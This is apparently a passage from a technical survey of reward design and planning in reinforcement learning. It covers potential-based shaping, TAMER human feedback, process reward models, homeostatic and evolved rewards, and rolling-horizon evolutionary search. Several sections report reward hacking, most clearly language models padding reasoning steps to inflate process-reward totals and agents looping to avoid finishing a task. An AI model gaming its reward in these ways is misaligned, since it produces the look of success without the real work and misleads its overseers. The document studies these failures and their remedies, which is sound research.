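The theorem concerns the best policy, but an agent with limited time may learn a much worse one. Suppose the agent in the example can also stay where it is. If the potential is minus the distance, each step it stays at A earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. Staying there forever is worth only 2.0, compared with 4.7 for finishing. But suppose the agent initially values every action at zero and always chooses the one it values most. If it happens to stay first, the bonus makes staying look better than an action it has never tried, so it will stay at A forever unless something makes it explore.

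Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another way of understanding such failures. Many agents learn Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives a potential-based bonus, while the other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values for every action in state s. After the same experiences, the prediction errors of the two learners are identical. For the first learner, the error is

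[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. For the second, γΦ(s′) comes from the higher starting values in the next state, and −Φ(s) comes from the higher starting value of the action just taken. The errors therefore match at every update. Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the differences between those actions match too. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on these differences, so the two learners behave identically.

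The designer's potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about the value of each state, which the agent corrects as it learns. In the example, the guess is −2 at A and −1 at B, although the true values are 2.7 and 3. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can make the time an agent needs to reach a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If starting values are too high and the environment is predictable, the time grows much more slowly, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, so it tries another. Under the theorem, both sets of potentials would be equally safe if the designer added 5 to the potentials of A and B and left the goal at zero, but the change would turn the bonus of 0.2 for staying at A into a penalty of 0.3, giving the agent a reason to move.

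The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With 2.7 at A and 3 at B, a step from A to B has a total reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0. The final step also has a total reward of zero, because the goal reward of 3 cancels the loss of B's potential. A step back from B to A has a reward of −0.57. Every correct step gets zero and every wrong one gets a negative reward, so the agent no longer has to wait to find out which choices were right. But a designer who knew all these values would already have solved the task, much like Turing when he trained his P-type machine from a finished table. In practice, the potential is an estimate, and Parr notes that a terrible estimate can slow learning and waste exploration.

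The theorem also doesn't fix a bad original reward. If the cleaning robot scores best by dumping out its dust and vacuuming it up again, a potential-based bonus keeps that policy optimal and may help the robot discover it sooner. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-race game in which the designers had misspecified the reward itself. This limit applies both to bonuses written by hand and to those produced by automated reward design.

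### Rewards from a human trainer

When nobody can write a suitable reward function, a person can watch the agent and reward it live. Knox and Stone developed a method for this called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer presses one key to approve of what the agent just did and another to disapprove. The agent uses these responses to learn a model that predicts how the trainer would rate each action in each state, and it normally takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the trainer does not respond, the agent makes no update, since the trainer may have looked away.

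TAMER is closer to Skinner's shaping than to the engineers' bonus, because the trainer can demand more as the agent improves and the method never mixes the trainer's signal with a reward from the task. It also does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when rating it, so the agent can choose actions based on the rating alone.

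Timing is still a problem, because people take at least about 0.2 seconds to respond. In the Mountain Car task, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acts roughly every 150 milliseconds, so a trainer cannot rate individual actions. TAMER spreads the credit for each key press over the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. This is much easier than working out which of thousands of past actions led to a reward at the end of a run.

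TAMER learned quickly. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The closest rival, a version of another learning algorithm, cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its developers rejected it because it had lost the skill by the fifth game and never recovered. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. Other methods overtook TAMER after far more practice. A genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, learned essentially nothing in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents did better on average over 20 episodes than standard reinforcement learning agents, though a standard agent tuned for the full 20 episodes had caught up after about five. The four Mountain Car trainers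 without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

Human ratings become a problem if an agent tries to maximise their sum, as it would with ordinary rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined records from 46 trainers in earlier experiments and found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given mostly positive reward. If a trainer approves of most moves, some loop of moves will probably earn a positive total. Reaching the goal ends the run and cuts off the rewards, so an agent that values distant rewards highly has a reason to avoid finishing. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

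Knox and Stone tested it in Mountain Car by training new agents to maximise the ratings predicted by models of 19 people's ratings, using different values of γ. Each episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal. With γ at 1, the agents ended up with the worst possible performance with all 19 models, and with γ at 0.99 this happened with 18 of them. The agents were still learning, because for every model they collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. They watched agents trained on five of the models, and all of these agents went round in loops.

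The people in that experiment had trained agents that looked only at immediate reward, and they might have rated a more far-sighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained an agent live to cross a small grid. Each person's agent used one of five values of γ, and the person could adapt to its behaviour. Success still fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was clear, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not statistically significant. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Some trainers had tried to adapt, and one whose agent used a γ of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked.

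Setting γ to 0, as TAMER does, removes the incentive to loop, but the agent can then learn only which actions the trainer likes, not the goal behind them. If someone blocks the usual route, an agent that knows only the trainer's ratings may keep trying it, while one that knows the goal can look for another. A far-sighted agent could also find a better method than any the trainer knows. Knox and Stone were cautious about recommending a γ of 0 in general, because different instructions or a different rating scale might have changed their results. Their argument about loops also applies specifically to tasks in which reaching the goal ends the run.

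### Scoring the steps of a language model

A single score for a language model's whole answer also rewards its useless steps, so a designer may have an evaluator score each reasoning step instead. This evaluator is often another language model trained for the purpose, called a process reward model. Its scores give the model being trained feedback even when it never reaches a correct answer, but adding them up can create the same incentive as the bicycle's bonus.

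Suppose each step scores between 0 and 1, a correct final answer earns 1 more, and there is no discounting. A correct solution with four steps that score 0.9 each earns 4.6. An answer with ten steps that sensibly restate the problem, scoring 0.8 each, earns 8 without solving it. The model can therefore raise its return by increasing the number of acceptable steps.

*Stop Summation*, a 2025 paper by Jie Cheng and colleagues, identifies this kind of adding up as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so the return from any point is the lowest score among the remaining steps. In the example above, the padded answer would get 0.8 for its steps and the real solution 0.9. In tests on three base models, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum reached about the same reasoning performance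 as rewarding correct final answers, in fewer training steps. For their best model, they also checked the final answer on a small share of the problems, which reduced reward hacking further. Using the minimum removes the reward for padding, but the evaluator can still give a high score to a bad step.

Potential-based shaping is another way to use step scores. Let Φ be the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and set it to zero once the answer is complete. Each step earns the change in Φ. A step that raises Φ from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 0.2, and one that only restates the problem earns nothing. Over a complete answer, the bonuses always add up to minus the starting value of Φ, so padding cannot raise the total.

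When a policy gradient credits each step with the rewards from that point on, a step that begins with the evaluator's estimate at Φ(s) has a return equal to the final score minus Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline. Suppose a failed answer scores 0 and contains a mistake that cuts the estimate from 0.7 to 0.1. The mistaken step gets −0.7, while the step after it gets only −0.1. Errors in the evaluator's estimates make these updates noisier, but on average they do not change which answers the training favours. The final answer must still be scored correctly, because that score alone determines which complete answer earns the most.

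## Reward signals modelled on pleasure and pain

A teacher supplied the pleasure and pain for Turing's P-type machine, and most designers since have written the reward into a program. An animal's rewards depend on the state of its body, so food is much more rewarding to a hungry rat than to one that has just eaten. Some designers copy this by giving an agent a simulated body whose supplies run down.

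### Reward as the easing of a need

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early theory of this kind by the psychologist Clark Hull. According to Hull, a shortage of food or water creates a drive, and behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin put the idea into mathematical form in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014). Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps quantities such as body temperature near a set point. If D is the distance between the body's present state and its set points, the reward for a step is the amount by which D falls:

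r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent is 30 units short of energy and 40 short of water. The straight-line distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the next step might go as follows:

| What happens | Energy shortfall | Water shortfall | New D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent eats 10 units | 20 | 40 | 44.7 | 5.3 |
| The agent drinks 10 units | 30 | 30 | 42.4 | 7.6 |
| The agent waits | 31 | 41 | 51.4 | −1.4 |

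The drink earns a larger reward than the food because the agent is shorter of water than of energy. If the agent had all the energy it needed and was 40 units short of water, another bite would take it 10 units past the energy set point and raise D from 40 to 41.2, for a reward of −1.2. Because the reward already penalizes overeating, the designer doesn't need a separate rule against it.

This reward looks like a potential-based bonus with −D as the potential, except that the discount is missing. Here the omission is essential. In a run that never ends, a proper potential-based bonus adds up to the same total whatever the agent does, so an agent with no other reward would have nothing to learn. With the discount left out of the formula, the return is

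G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the distance at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the distances after each step. The agent gets the highest return by keeping all the later distances small. It can't profit by starving itself to enjoy a bigger meal, because the rise in D costs as much as the meal gives back, and the cost comes first. If γ were 1, the rewards in a finished run would add up to D at the start minus D at the end, and an agent that nearly died on the way could score as well as one that ate regularly.

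A pleasure signal can also ignore the body altogether. In *Experiments with a Pleasure-Seeking Automaton* (1968), J. E. Doran placed a simulated automaton in a 10 by 10 enclosure and gave each situation a desirability of

50 − (distance + 3 × wall number)

The best place, the "nest", had a desirability of 47. Elsewhere there were local maxima, which were better than any situation one move away but worse than the nest. The formula suggests how these can arise. Desirability can't exceed 44 for wall 2, and switching to wall 1 from a distance of 5 would lower it to 42 before it could climb towards 47, so an automaton that accepts only immediate improvements stops at 44.

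Doran's automaton explored and planned, so it could get past such a point by planning a route through a few worse situations to a better one. But it could only plan with what it had found by exploring. If an automaton stops when it knows of no better situation, and it has explored too little, it will settle in the wrong place. Doran's automaton can stop for good at the nest, whereas an agent with a body has to keep going because its needs return.

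### Wanting and liking

In everyday speech, pleasure covers both enjoying something and being drawn to it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates the two as liking and wanting. In 1998 he and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar solution reached their mouths. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting. They called this incentive salience, meaning the pull that a cue exerts on behaviour. This role differs from signalling a prediction error.

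Berridge and his colleagues treat learning as a component of reward separate from liking and wanting. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, match liking to an artificial agent's reward function, wanting to its learned policy, and learning to the process that estimates the value of each state. The comparison is loose, because a standard agent's policy comes from past rewards and changes only when the agent learns, whereas a hungry animal can want a food more as soon as its body needs it.

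Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, built a robot in which pleasure acts on wanting directly and the robot learns nothing. They used a Nao, a small humanoid, in an arena two metres square, where red balls counted as food and green balls as drink. The robot had an energy deficit and a water deficit, each growing by 0.4 a second, and it "died" if either reached 100. A bite or a sip took 10 off. For each need, the program computed

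motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The cue was the apparent size of the largest suitable ball in view, or zero if there was none. The stronger motivation had priority in using the robot's legs and arms. A simulated hormone representing pleasure set α.

Suppose the robot is eating, with a hunger deficit of 40 and a food cue of 1, while its thirst deficit is 50 and it can see no drink. With the hormone at its background level, α is 0.1, so the motivation to eat is 44. The motivation to drink is 50, so the robot leaves to look for water. In the experiment, a bite that began to reduce a deficit released about 16 more units of hormone, briefly raising α to 0.26. The motivation to eat would then be 50.4, just enough to keep the robot eating. Half of the extra hormone disappeared within 3.3 seconds.

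Lewis and Cañamero compared this need-based pleasure with three constant levels of α, which represent pleasure unrelated to needs. They tested each setting in ten runs of up to six minutes in an easy arena, where the robot could readily see both kinds of ball, and another ten in a harder arena, where a box blocked the view and the food and drink were in separate areas. The discomfort score ranges from 0 to 100, where 100 means death.

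| Setting | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, hard arena | Deaths, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| α fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| α fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| α fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| α set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

Every robot survived in the easy arena, and more constant pleasure meant less discomfort. In the hard arena, the highest setting still had the lowest average discomfort, but four robots died, compared with two at the middle setting. A robot strongly attracted to whatever it could see kept reducing its smaller deficit while the larger one approached the fatal limit. The difference in deaths is weak evidence with only ten runs per setting, but the mechanism is plausible, and the gap between the robots' deficits widened as α rose.

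Need-based pleasure did no better than a moderate constant level, but Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned it and were more interested in how it changed behaviour. With a fixed α, a robot that stayed longer at a meal also got distracted more often by balls it didn't urgently need. The hormone separated these tendencies because it rose during a meal and had usually faded by the time the robot was searching.

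A further experiment added pleasure that served no need. The arena had six food balls and two drink balls, and in some runs eating or drinking released an extra 40 units of hormone regardless of nourishment. Four of ten robots died without the extra pleasure, and three died when eating was more pleasurable. Only one died when drinking, the scarce option, was more pleasurable, because the robots then stocked up when they found water.

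The extra pleasure from food also reduced average discomfort, from 57.6 to 52.2, which surprised Lewis and Cañamero. They explain that the robot kept eating after thirst had become its greater need, so it drank for longer when it reached water, and both supplies ended up fuller. They also warn that if pleasure is separated from nourishment, a robot may come across something very pleasurable to eat that does little for its needs.

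### Why the best reward may differ from fitness

Hull's theory does not easily explain behaviour that meets no bodily need. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window, and animals with no unmet needs will work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Children explore very soon after birth, and exploration keeps its appeal even when food never follows it. This counts against the possible defence that exploring became rewarding through association with food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration innately rewarding because it helped earlier generations to reproduce.

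They then asked whether a search over reward functions would produce something similar for artificial agents. Each agent learns during its life from the reward function it was given. An outer search tries many reward functions and ranks each one by the average fitness of agents that learned from it, over a range of environments. If fitness is the number of meals eaten, the obvious reward is a point for each meal. That reward is among the candidates, so the best candidate will do at least as well, and the experiment tests whether another does better.

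Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions in an experiment on a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 on each step. In one condition there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing an agent did in that time could raise its fitness.

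The best reward function found gave a high reward for having just eaten, and it also made opening a box more rewarding than staying hungry beside a closed one. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes during the first half of their lives, so they had already learned where the boxes were when the food arrived. They then ran back and forth between the two boxes, which takes fewer steps on average than waiting for one box to close. Agents with the best reward based on meals alone mostly stayed near a single box. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the best one did, but these agents didn't take the time to eat.

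The difference was much larger in a grid of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. After the agent ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor, which the agent could see only from the same square. The agent planned using a model built on the assumption that the agent could observe everything relevant, so it expected food where it had found food before. When it was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck in most of the environments and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The best reward function put a large weight on actions the agent had not taken recently in that place and a smaller weight on eating. With this reward, the agent ate several orders of magnitude more worms in its 10,000 steps, even though its model was no more accurate.

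In both cases the extra reward made up for a weakness in the learner. The box agents had short lives, and the worm agent could not see its food. With unlimited time, a full view and an unchanging world, rewarding meals alone would have been enough. Singh and colleagues note that potential-based bonuses can't make up for these weaknesses. Such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged and their influence fades with learning, whereas the worm agent had to keep exploring all its life.

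### When learning works against reproduction

A reward can also leave out something the whole population depends on. In the 2008 simulation study *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben let agents decide when to mate. They started with 500 agents on a 200 by 200 grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant drained twice the energy that an edible one supplied, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Each agent inherited a decision tree, a set of branching rules for choosing actions, and could adjust some of its preferences by reinforcement learning. Its children inherited only the original preferences.

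With evolution alone, the population died out after about 1,000 time steps. Griffioen and colleagues then added learning, using the energy gained or lost from each action as its reward. The population lasted longer but had almost disappeared by step 15,000. Each parent gave a third of its energy to a newborn, so mating usually lost more energy than any other action, and the agents learned to avoid it. They reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, while their average age was only 1,000 steps.

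When Griffioen and colleagues gave mating a fixed reward, regardless of how much energy it used, the population survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, because almost everything else the agents did had a negative reward. Rewards of 10,000 and 1,000,000 led to more mating. The energy reward had worked as an estimate of what was good for one agent, but it penalized the energy loss from mating, which the population needed to survive.

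Early in the runs, the learning agents chose plants no better than agents without learning, and survived largely by doing nothing, which saved energy. In a milder world, where a poisonous plant took only as much energy as an edible one gave, evolution alone kept the population going. There the agents without learning got better at choosing plants sooner than the learning agents did, because the poor eaters among them died. Learning had kept poor eaters alive, so selection was slower to remove them.

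### Rewards in a changing environment

Kanagawa and Doya let the reward itself evolve and set no fitness score. In their simulation, agents hunt for food in a flat, walled world. A well-fed agent is more likely to have a child and less likely to die. The child receives some of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of its reward function, but starts with a random policy and has to learn how to behave. The reward on each step is

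r = w(food) × food eaten + 0.01 × w(movement) × effort

The weights w(food) and w(movement) started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4. Movement uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected a penalty for it to evolve. A slight penalty evolved in three runs, but a large reward evolved in the other two.

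Kanagawa and Doya suspect that rewarding movement helps a newborn, which otherwise gets no useful signal until it happens to find food, but makes an adult waste energy once it knows how to forage. When they concentrated the food in one area and moved that area from corner to corner, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs. In a smaller world, where food was much denser, the weight on food was slightly positive but rarely became large, and the weight on movement showed no clear tendency. They think selection was weaker there because food was so easy to get.

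In most runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for poisonous food, although eating it drained about half as much energy as a normal item supplied (the paper gives both 0.4 and 0.6, against 1 for normal food). Their reward for normal food was still larger, which apparently kept them alive. An evolved reward function may therefore include parts that harm the agent, as long as the harm is small enough in the environment where it evolved. The reward for poison could be much more harmful if normal food became scarce.

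A reward that works in one environment can misdirect the agent in another. The Nao robot experiment provides the clearest direct comparison. The same high setting of α produced the most comfortable robots in the easy arena but led to more deaths than a moderate setting in the hard one. Kanagawa and Doya evolved separate populations for each kind of world and showed that different conditions favour different rewards, but they did not test an evolved population in a new world.

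Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, changed the conditions during a run. His simulated creatures, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world of 20 by 20 metres, where they eat plants, exchange objects and services, reproduce and die. Each Ent's reward has several components, each with its own coefficient. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component should bring over time. It adjusts both in light of its own experience and passes them on to its offspring. Bailey calls the method RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation.

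An agent with a fixed reward can respond to change only by finding another way to meet the same objective, but the Ents' objectives could also shift. Their population abandoned a harmful behaviour that the reward had at first encouraged, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items, without anyone adjusting the coefficients. The coefficients could change with each generation's experience, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's agents depended on a useful mutation spreading.

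Bailey deliberately avoided setting a permanent objective, and only survival determined which Ents left descendants. That suits a simulated ecosystem, but someone who wants clean floors has an objective that survival doesn't measure. Cleaning robots that revised their rewards this way might come to value whatever kept them charged and working, and would keep cleaning only if their survival depended on it.

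## Evolutionary search over sequences of actions

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, evolution took hundreds of generations to shape a reward. An agent can also run a much smaller evolutionary search before each action. It evolves a population of plans, tests them in simulation, carries out the first action of the best plan and then searches again. The agent has no policy to train, so it can play a game it has never seen before.

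The search needs a forward model, which is a simulator that predicts the state an action would lead to, and a score for the state in which a plan ends. The number of steps a plan covers is its horizon. Video games are convenient for testing the method because the game's own code can serve as the forward model. Diego Perez and colleagues introduced the method in video games in 2013, and researchers now call it rolling horizon evolution because the horizon moves one step forward with every action the agent takes.

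### One decision, step by step

Gaina, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*, describe the basic algorithm and many variations on it. A common version works like this:

1. Draw a population of action sequences at random, all of the same length.
2. Run each sequence through the forward model from the current state, one action at a time.
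3. Score the state at the end of each sequence. This score is the sequence's fitness.
4. Copy the best sequence or sequences unchanged into the next generation.
5. Select parents, for example by picking some sequences at random and taking the fittest of them.
6. Cross two parents to make a child, taking the action at each position from either parent with equal probability. Then mutate the child by changing about one action at random.
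7. Score the children, and fill the rest of the next generation with the best of the parents and children. Repeat from step 4 until time runs out.
8. Play only the first action of the fittest sequence.
9. Delete that action from the front of every sequence, add a random action at the end, and return to step 2 with the new state of the game.

Suppose one parent is "left, left, right, stay" and the other is "right, left, stay, stay". A possible child is "right, left, right, stay". Changing the first action of a plan usually matters more than changing the last, because the agent then takes every later action from a different place.

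The usual score for an end state s is

h(s) = 1 if the agent has won, 0 if it has lost, and otherwise the game score scaled to lie between 0 and 1

Most plans end long before the game does, so the points usually determine which plan is fittest. The points are a proxy for winning, and the search will select a plan that collects points even if the plan makes winning less likely.

The games in these experiments allow 40 milliseconds per decision. Researchers often limit calls to the forward model instead, so that the results don't depend on the computer's speed. Simulating one action takes one call, so a sequence of 20 actions uses 20 calls.

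Liu, Pérez-Liébana and Lucas (2016) point out in *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* that industrial controllers use the same scheme of planning ahead, applying only the first action and planning again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

### Results in video games

In *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing*, Gaina, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested how population size and sequence length affect play. They used 20 games from the General Video Game AI collection, which includes versions of arcade games and puzzles, and played each game 100 times per setting. Each decision was limited to 480 model calls. The table gives the percentage of games won for some of their settings, with an average standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

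| Population | Length 6 | Length 10 | Length 14 | Length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.45 | 37.95 | 34.20 | 33.15 |
| 5 | 42.55 | 44.65 | 43.80 | 46.05 |
| 10 | 42.25 | 44.05 | 45.05 | 46.80 |
| 20 | 42.75 | 44.75 | 46.45 | 47.50 |

A larger population helped at every length, and in the game *Chopper* it raised the win rate from an average of 29% to 98%. Longer sequences helped only when the population was large enough. With a population of one, the search can only change one action at a time and keep the change if it improves the score. In *Plaque Attack*, that search won 68% of games with short sequences, 83% with somewhat longer ones and 55% with the longest. With a population of five, the win rate rose steadily from 79% to 97% as the sequences got longer.

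The best setting in the table involves very little evolution. Its 20 sequences of 20 actions use 400 of the 480 calls, which leaves enough for only four children. Gaina and colleagues therefore also tried 24 random sequences of length 20, which used the whole budget before any selection or mutation. This random search won 46.60% of games, about the same as the best evolutionary settings. With four times the budget, enough for four generations, the win rate rose only to 48.25%. At these budgets, most of the benefit came from simulating many long plans and choosing the best, and evolution added little.

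The main alternative in this field is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves, spends more simulations on the branches that have done well, and finishes each simulation with random moves. With 480 calls, it won 41.45% of games, fewer than rolling horizon evolution with sequences of the same depth and a population of five or more. The gap came from the ten deterministic games, where tree search won 22.20% and random search 32.90%. In the ten games with random events, both methods won about 60%. Tree search still ranked above random search when agents received points for their place in each game, so its results were more even across games than its average suggests.

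*Rolling Horizon NEAT for General Video Game Playing* (Perez-Liebana, Alam and Gaina, 2020) later compared the two methods at 1,000 calls per decision and reported win rates of 44.8% for rolling horizon evolution and 42.65% for tree search. Win rates varied so much between games that this difference means little.

Tuning the algorithm to a particular game can make a larger difference. In their 2020 experiments, Gaina and colleagues used another evolutionary algorithm to search about 400 million combinations of settings. The win rate rose from 65% to 84% in *Sea Quest* and from 11% to 41% in *Camel Race*, but stayed at or near zero in three other games. It fell in a few games, including *Escape*, where it went from 46% to 32%. The tuning program tested each combination on only five plays, so it could replace a good combination with a worse one that happened to do well in those plays.

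### Continuous actions and the cross-entropy method

A robot's motor command can take any value within a range, while a game character chooses from a short list of moves. Planners for problems with continuous actions often use the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997. It fits a probability distribution to the selected candidates and draws the next generation from it. *The N-Tuple Bandit Evolutionary Algorithm for Game Agent Optimisation* (Lucas, Liu and Perez-Liebana, 2018) describes the family this method belongs to as evolutionary algorithms without crossover or mutation.

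The pseudo-code in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) starts with a normal distribution over whole action sequences. The planner samples sequences, runs each through the forward model and measures how far the predicted end state is from the goal. It keeps the best few, called the elite, and uses their mean and spread to define the distribution for the next round.

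Suppose a plan has only one action, the distance a robot drives forward, and the dust is 1.2 metres away. The search draws six candidates from a first distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1: −1.4, −0.6, −0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. The elite are the three closest to 1.2, which are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. Their mean is 0.97 and their standard deviation is 0.49, so the next six candidates will mostly fall between about 0.5 and 1.5. The distribution narrows after a few rounds. If the elite is too small, this can happen before the search has found the best region.

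A real plan needs more samples because it has many actions, each with several components. In one experiment, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) simulates 300 candidate sequences in each of 15 rounds, 4,500 in total, and selects an elite of ten from each round. It then executes the first action of the best sequence.

If the robot's designer has no simulator, the agent can learn a forward model from experience. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) combined such a model with the cross-entropy method in PETS, the system presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes the PETS planner as an evolutionary search for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. PETS executes the first action in the sequence, plans again,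 and uses what happened to improve the model.

On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed one-eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization. Those two methods train a policy by reward without learning a forward model. An agent that learns a forward model can learn more from each step, because every step shows how the robot moves, whether or not it earns a reward. The designer can also reuse the model for a new task by changing the reward.

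### A corridor with two prizes

A small example shows several weaknesses of searching over sequences. An agent stands in a corridor and can move left, move right or stay. A prize worth 1 lies two steps to the left, and a prize worth 10 lies five steps to the right. The agent collects a prize by reaching it, and a plan's fitness is the total value of the prizes the agent has collected by the end of the plan.

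With a horizon of 4, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible plans. None can reach the large prize, and 20 of them collect the small one. More computing time won't help, because even a search that tries all 81 plans will send the agent left.

With a horizon of 5, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible action sequences. Only one, moving right five times, reaches the large prize, while 72 others reach the small prize. A starting population of 20 random sequences has about an 8% chance of including the one that reaches the large prize, and almost certainly includes at least one that reaches the small prize.

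Evolution does little to improve these odds. A plan that moves right four times and then stays is one change away from the best plan, but it scores 0, the same as standing still. Plans that score 1 by moving left become the parents instead, and their children tend to move left too.

Even if the search finds a plan that reaches the large prize, it may lose that plan after the agent's first move. That move to the right leaves the agent four steps from the prize. If it starts a new search from scratch, 7 of the 243 possible plans reach the prize, and 20 random sequences will miss all seven more than half the time. The agent may then turn back for the small prize, which is still in range. Carrying over the old plans, as in step 9 of the algorithm, prevents this because the population already contains the remaining four moves to the right.

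In the tuning experiments of Gaina and colleagues, carrying plans over between decisions worked best in 17 of the 20 games. When Perez-Liebana and colleagues evolved small neural networks, carrying the population over between decisions raised the win rate from 15.54% to 30.45%.

### Too many possible plans

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten actions and 95 trillion sequences of 20. At one call per action, a limit of 480 calls is enough to evaluate 24 sequences of 20 actions.

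One remedy is to start from a sensible plan. In *Population Seeding Techniques for Rolling Horizon Evolution in General Video Game Playing*, Gaina, Lucas and Pérez-Liébana (2017) spent half of the budget on tree search, then filled the initial population with the best plan it found and altered copies of that plan. With a population of one and sequences of six actions, this method won significantly more often than a random start in ten of the 20 games and less often in two. With a population of 20 and sequences of 20 actions, it was better in none and worse in two.

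Gaina and colleagues also tried a starting plan that needed less computation, built by choosing whichever action gave the best immediate score. It improved results in six games at the smallest setting but worsened them in five at the largest. The harm probably occurred because near-copies of one greedy plan replaced the useful variety of plans in a large random population.

Another remedy is to hold each action for several steps. If every choice in the corridor lasted five steps, the large prize would be one of only three options. In *Camel Race*, where the agent has to cross a large, empty level, the best settings used this kind of repetition. But repetition makes control coarser, and in the spaceship battles that Liu and colleagues studied, shorter repeats always worked better.

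A planner can also use a tree to avoid simulating the same early actions repeatedly. At least in a deterministic world, sequences that start with the same actions pass through the same early states, so the tree can store those states once. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) compared tree-based planners with the cross-entropy method and similar planners, using the same learned models. The tree-based planners succeeded at least as often with a fraction of the computation.

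Finally, a trained policy can propose the candidates. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a policy that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions suggest eight action sequences at each step. A learned forward model chose among them. This raised the success rate on 16 simulated tasks from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the model, because all eight suggestions were bad and the model could only choose among them.

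### Scores that lead the wrong way

A score is deceptive when improving it leads the search away from the best outcome. In the corridor, the small prize makes the score deceptive, while the empty stretch on the right is flat and gives the search no guidance. Doran's automaton had a similar problem when it stopped at a place that was better than its surroundings but worse than the nest.

*Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of games whose rewards lead players away from the best strategy, and uses them to test agents that other researchers had entered in the General Video Game AI competition. Every agent failed on several kinds of deception, but their weaknesses differed. A follow-up, *Superstition in the Network* (2019), studies deep neural network agents trained by reward. It lists delayed gratification and delayed reward among the problems they still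 face, so a misleading score can defeat learning agents as well as planning agents.

Distance to the goal is a common score in robotics, but it can also be misleading. A robot arm may have to move its gripper away from the target to get into position for grasping. Alrasheed and colleagues note that a planner with a short horizon will register only the increase in distance.

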